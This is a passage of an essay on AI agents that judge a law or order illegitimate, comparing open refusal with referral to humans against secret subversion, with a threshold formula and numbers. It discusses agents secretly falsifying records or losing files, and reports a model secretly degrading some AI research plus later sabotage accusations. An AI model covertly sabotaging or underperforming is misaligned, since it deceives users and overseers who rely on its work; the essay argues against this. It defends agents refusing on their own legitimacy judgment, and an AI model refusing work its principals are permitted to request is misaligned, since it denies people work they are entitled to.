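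Under the remaining design, an agent that notices something wrong must stop, tell the user why, and refer the case to a person for a decision. This uses what agents are good at, such as comparing ten thousand benefit files, and leaves the decision to someone who can be required to explain it. But at ten minutes each, 20,930 referrals take about 3,500 hours, roughly two people's work for a year. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that agents would lose much of their efficiency if they had to consult human lawyers at every legal question, though these referrals arise in only about 2 per cent of tasks.

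The officer who gave the order is a poor choice to receive the agent's referral, and the officer's superiors may be too. In the German tax office that collected the property of deported Jews, everyone up to the minister would have approved the seizure. A tribunal or an ombudsman outside the council would be better, if one exists and is still independent. Otherwise, the agent can still decline openly, but its referral will achieve nothing.

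Open refusal with referral seems the best default, and it can use parts of the other designs. A published list can settle the clearest cases. The agent can use its own judgment to decide when to stop and ask, but it should not pretend to obey.

### Why secrecy needs more certainty

An agent that has concluded a law is illegitimate could also obstruct it in secret, for example by losing the nineteen-year-old's file or entering a false birth date. Whether it should act on a finding depends on how likely the finding is to be right, and on what happens if it is wrong. Let p now be the probability that the finding is right, g the good that acting on it does if so, and h the harm if not. Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than:

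h / (g + h)

Suppose that acting on a correct finding does 10 units of good. Referring a case by mistake causes a short delay, say 0.2 units of harm, so a referral is justified if the finding has at least about a 2 per cent chance of being correct. A mistaken refusal does more harm, say 1 unit, because the user has to find another way to get the work done, and this raises the threshold to about 9 per cent. Secretly falsifying a valid decision might do 90 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 90 per cent. Even if falsifying a decision did twice as much good when the finding was correct, the threshold would still be 82 per cent. The typical finding in the first country has a 1 in 22 chance of being correct, or about 4.5 per cent, which is enough for a referral but too low for a refusal and far too low for sabotage.

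The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to rate the harm of secret subversion so high. Someone who is wrongly refused knows it and can complain, whereas a false birth date goes unnoticed until an audit finds it, and by then other copies of the agent may have entered thousands. Secret subversion also damages trust in the work that the agent did properly.

In June 2026, Anthropic stated in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that safeguards would make the model less effective at some AI research without telling the user (Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologised, saying that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the safeguards.

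Suspicion continued after the policy ended. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models were sabotaging his machine learning research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that he had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. Anthropic denied degrading answers while the model was in use, but said it had limited some research skills in training. Breunig thinks the earlier secrecy explains much of the distrust, and adds that a model's apology for a mistake is no evidence of what caused it. The restriction had affected only a small share of users and a narrow subject. If people believed that agents might secretly disobey any law they judged illegitimate, they would suspect political motives behind every clerical error in a benefits office.

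In the country where half the law is illegitimate, a finding might be right 98 per cent of the time, which passes the 90 per cent test. Secret subversion would still be a bad general policy there, because the figure depends on the check working as well under a dictatorship as in the laboratory, and on nobody lying to the agent. The lawyer in Mississippi had better grounds because she knew of two dead witnesses, could tell a colleague outside the county what she was doing, and could answer for it later.

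Her case is also the hardest one for open refusal, because if she had refused to tell the judge where her client was, the deputy would have known to keep looking nearby. An agent can avoid some of that danger without lying if it never tells anyone where a person is hiding. Its refusal then gives no clue about this particular man. But under that policy, it must also refuse the honest judge in the next county.
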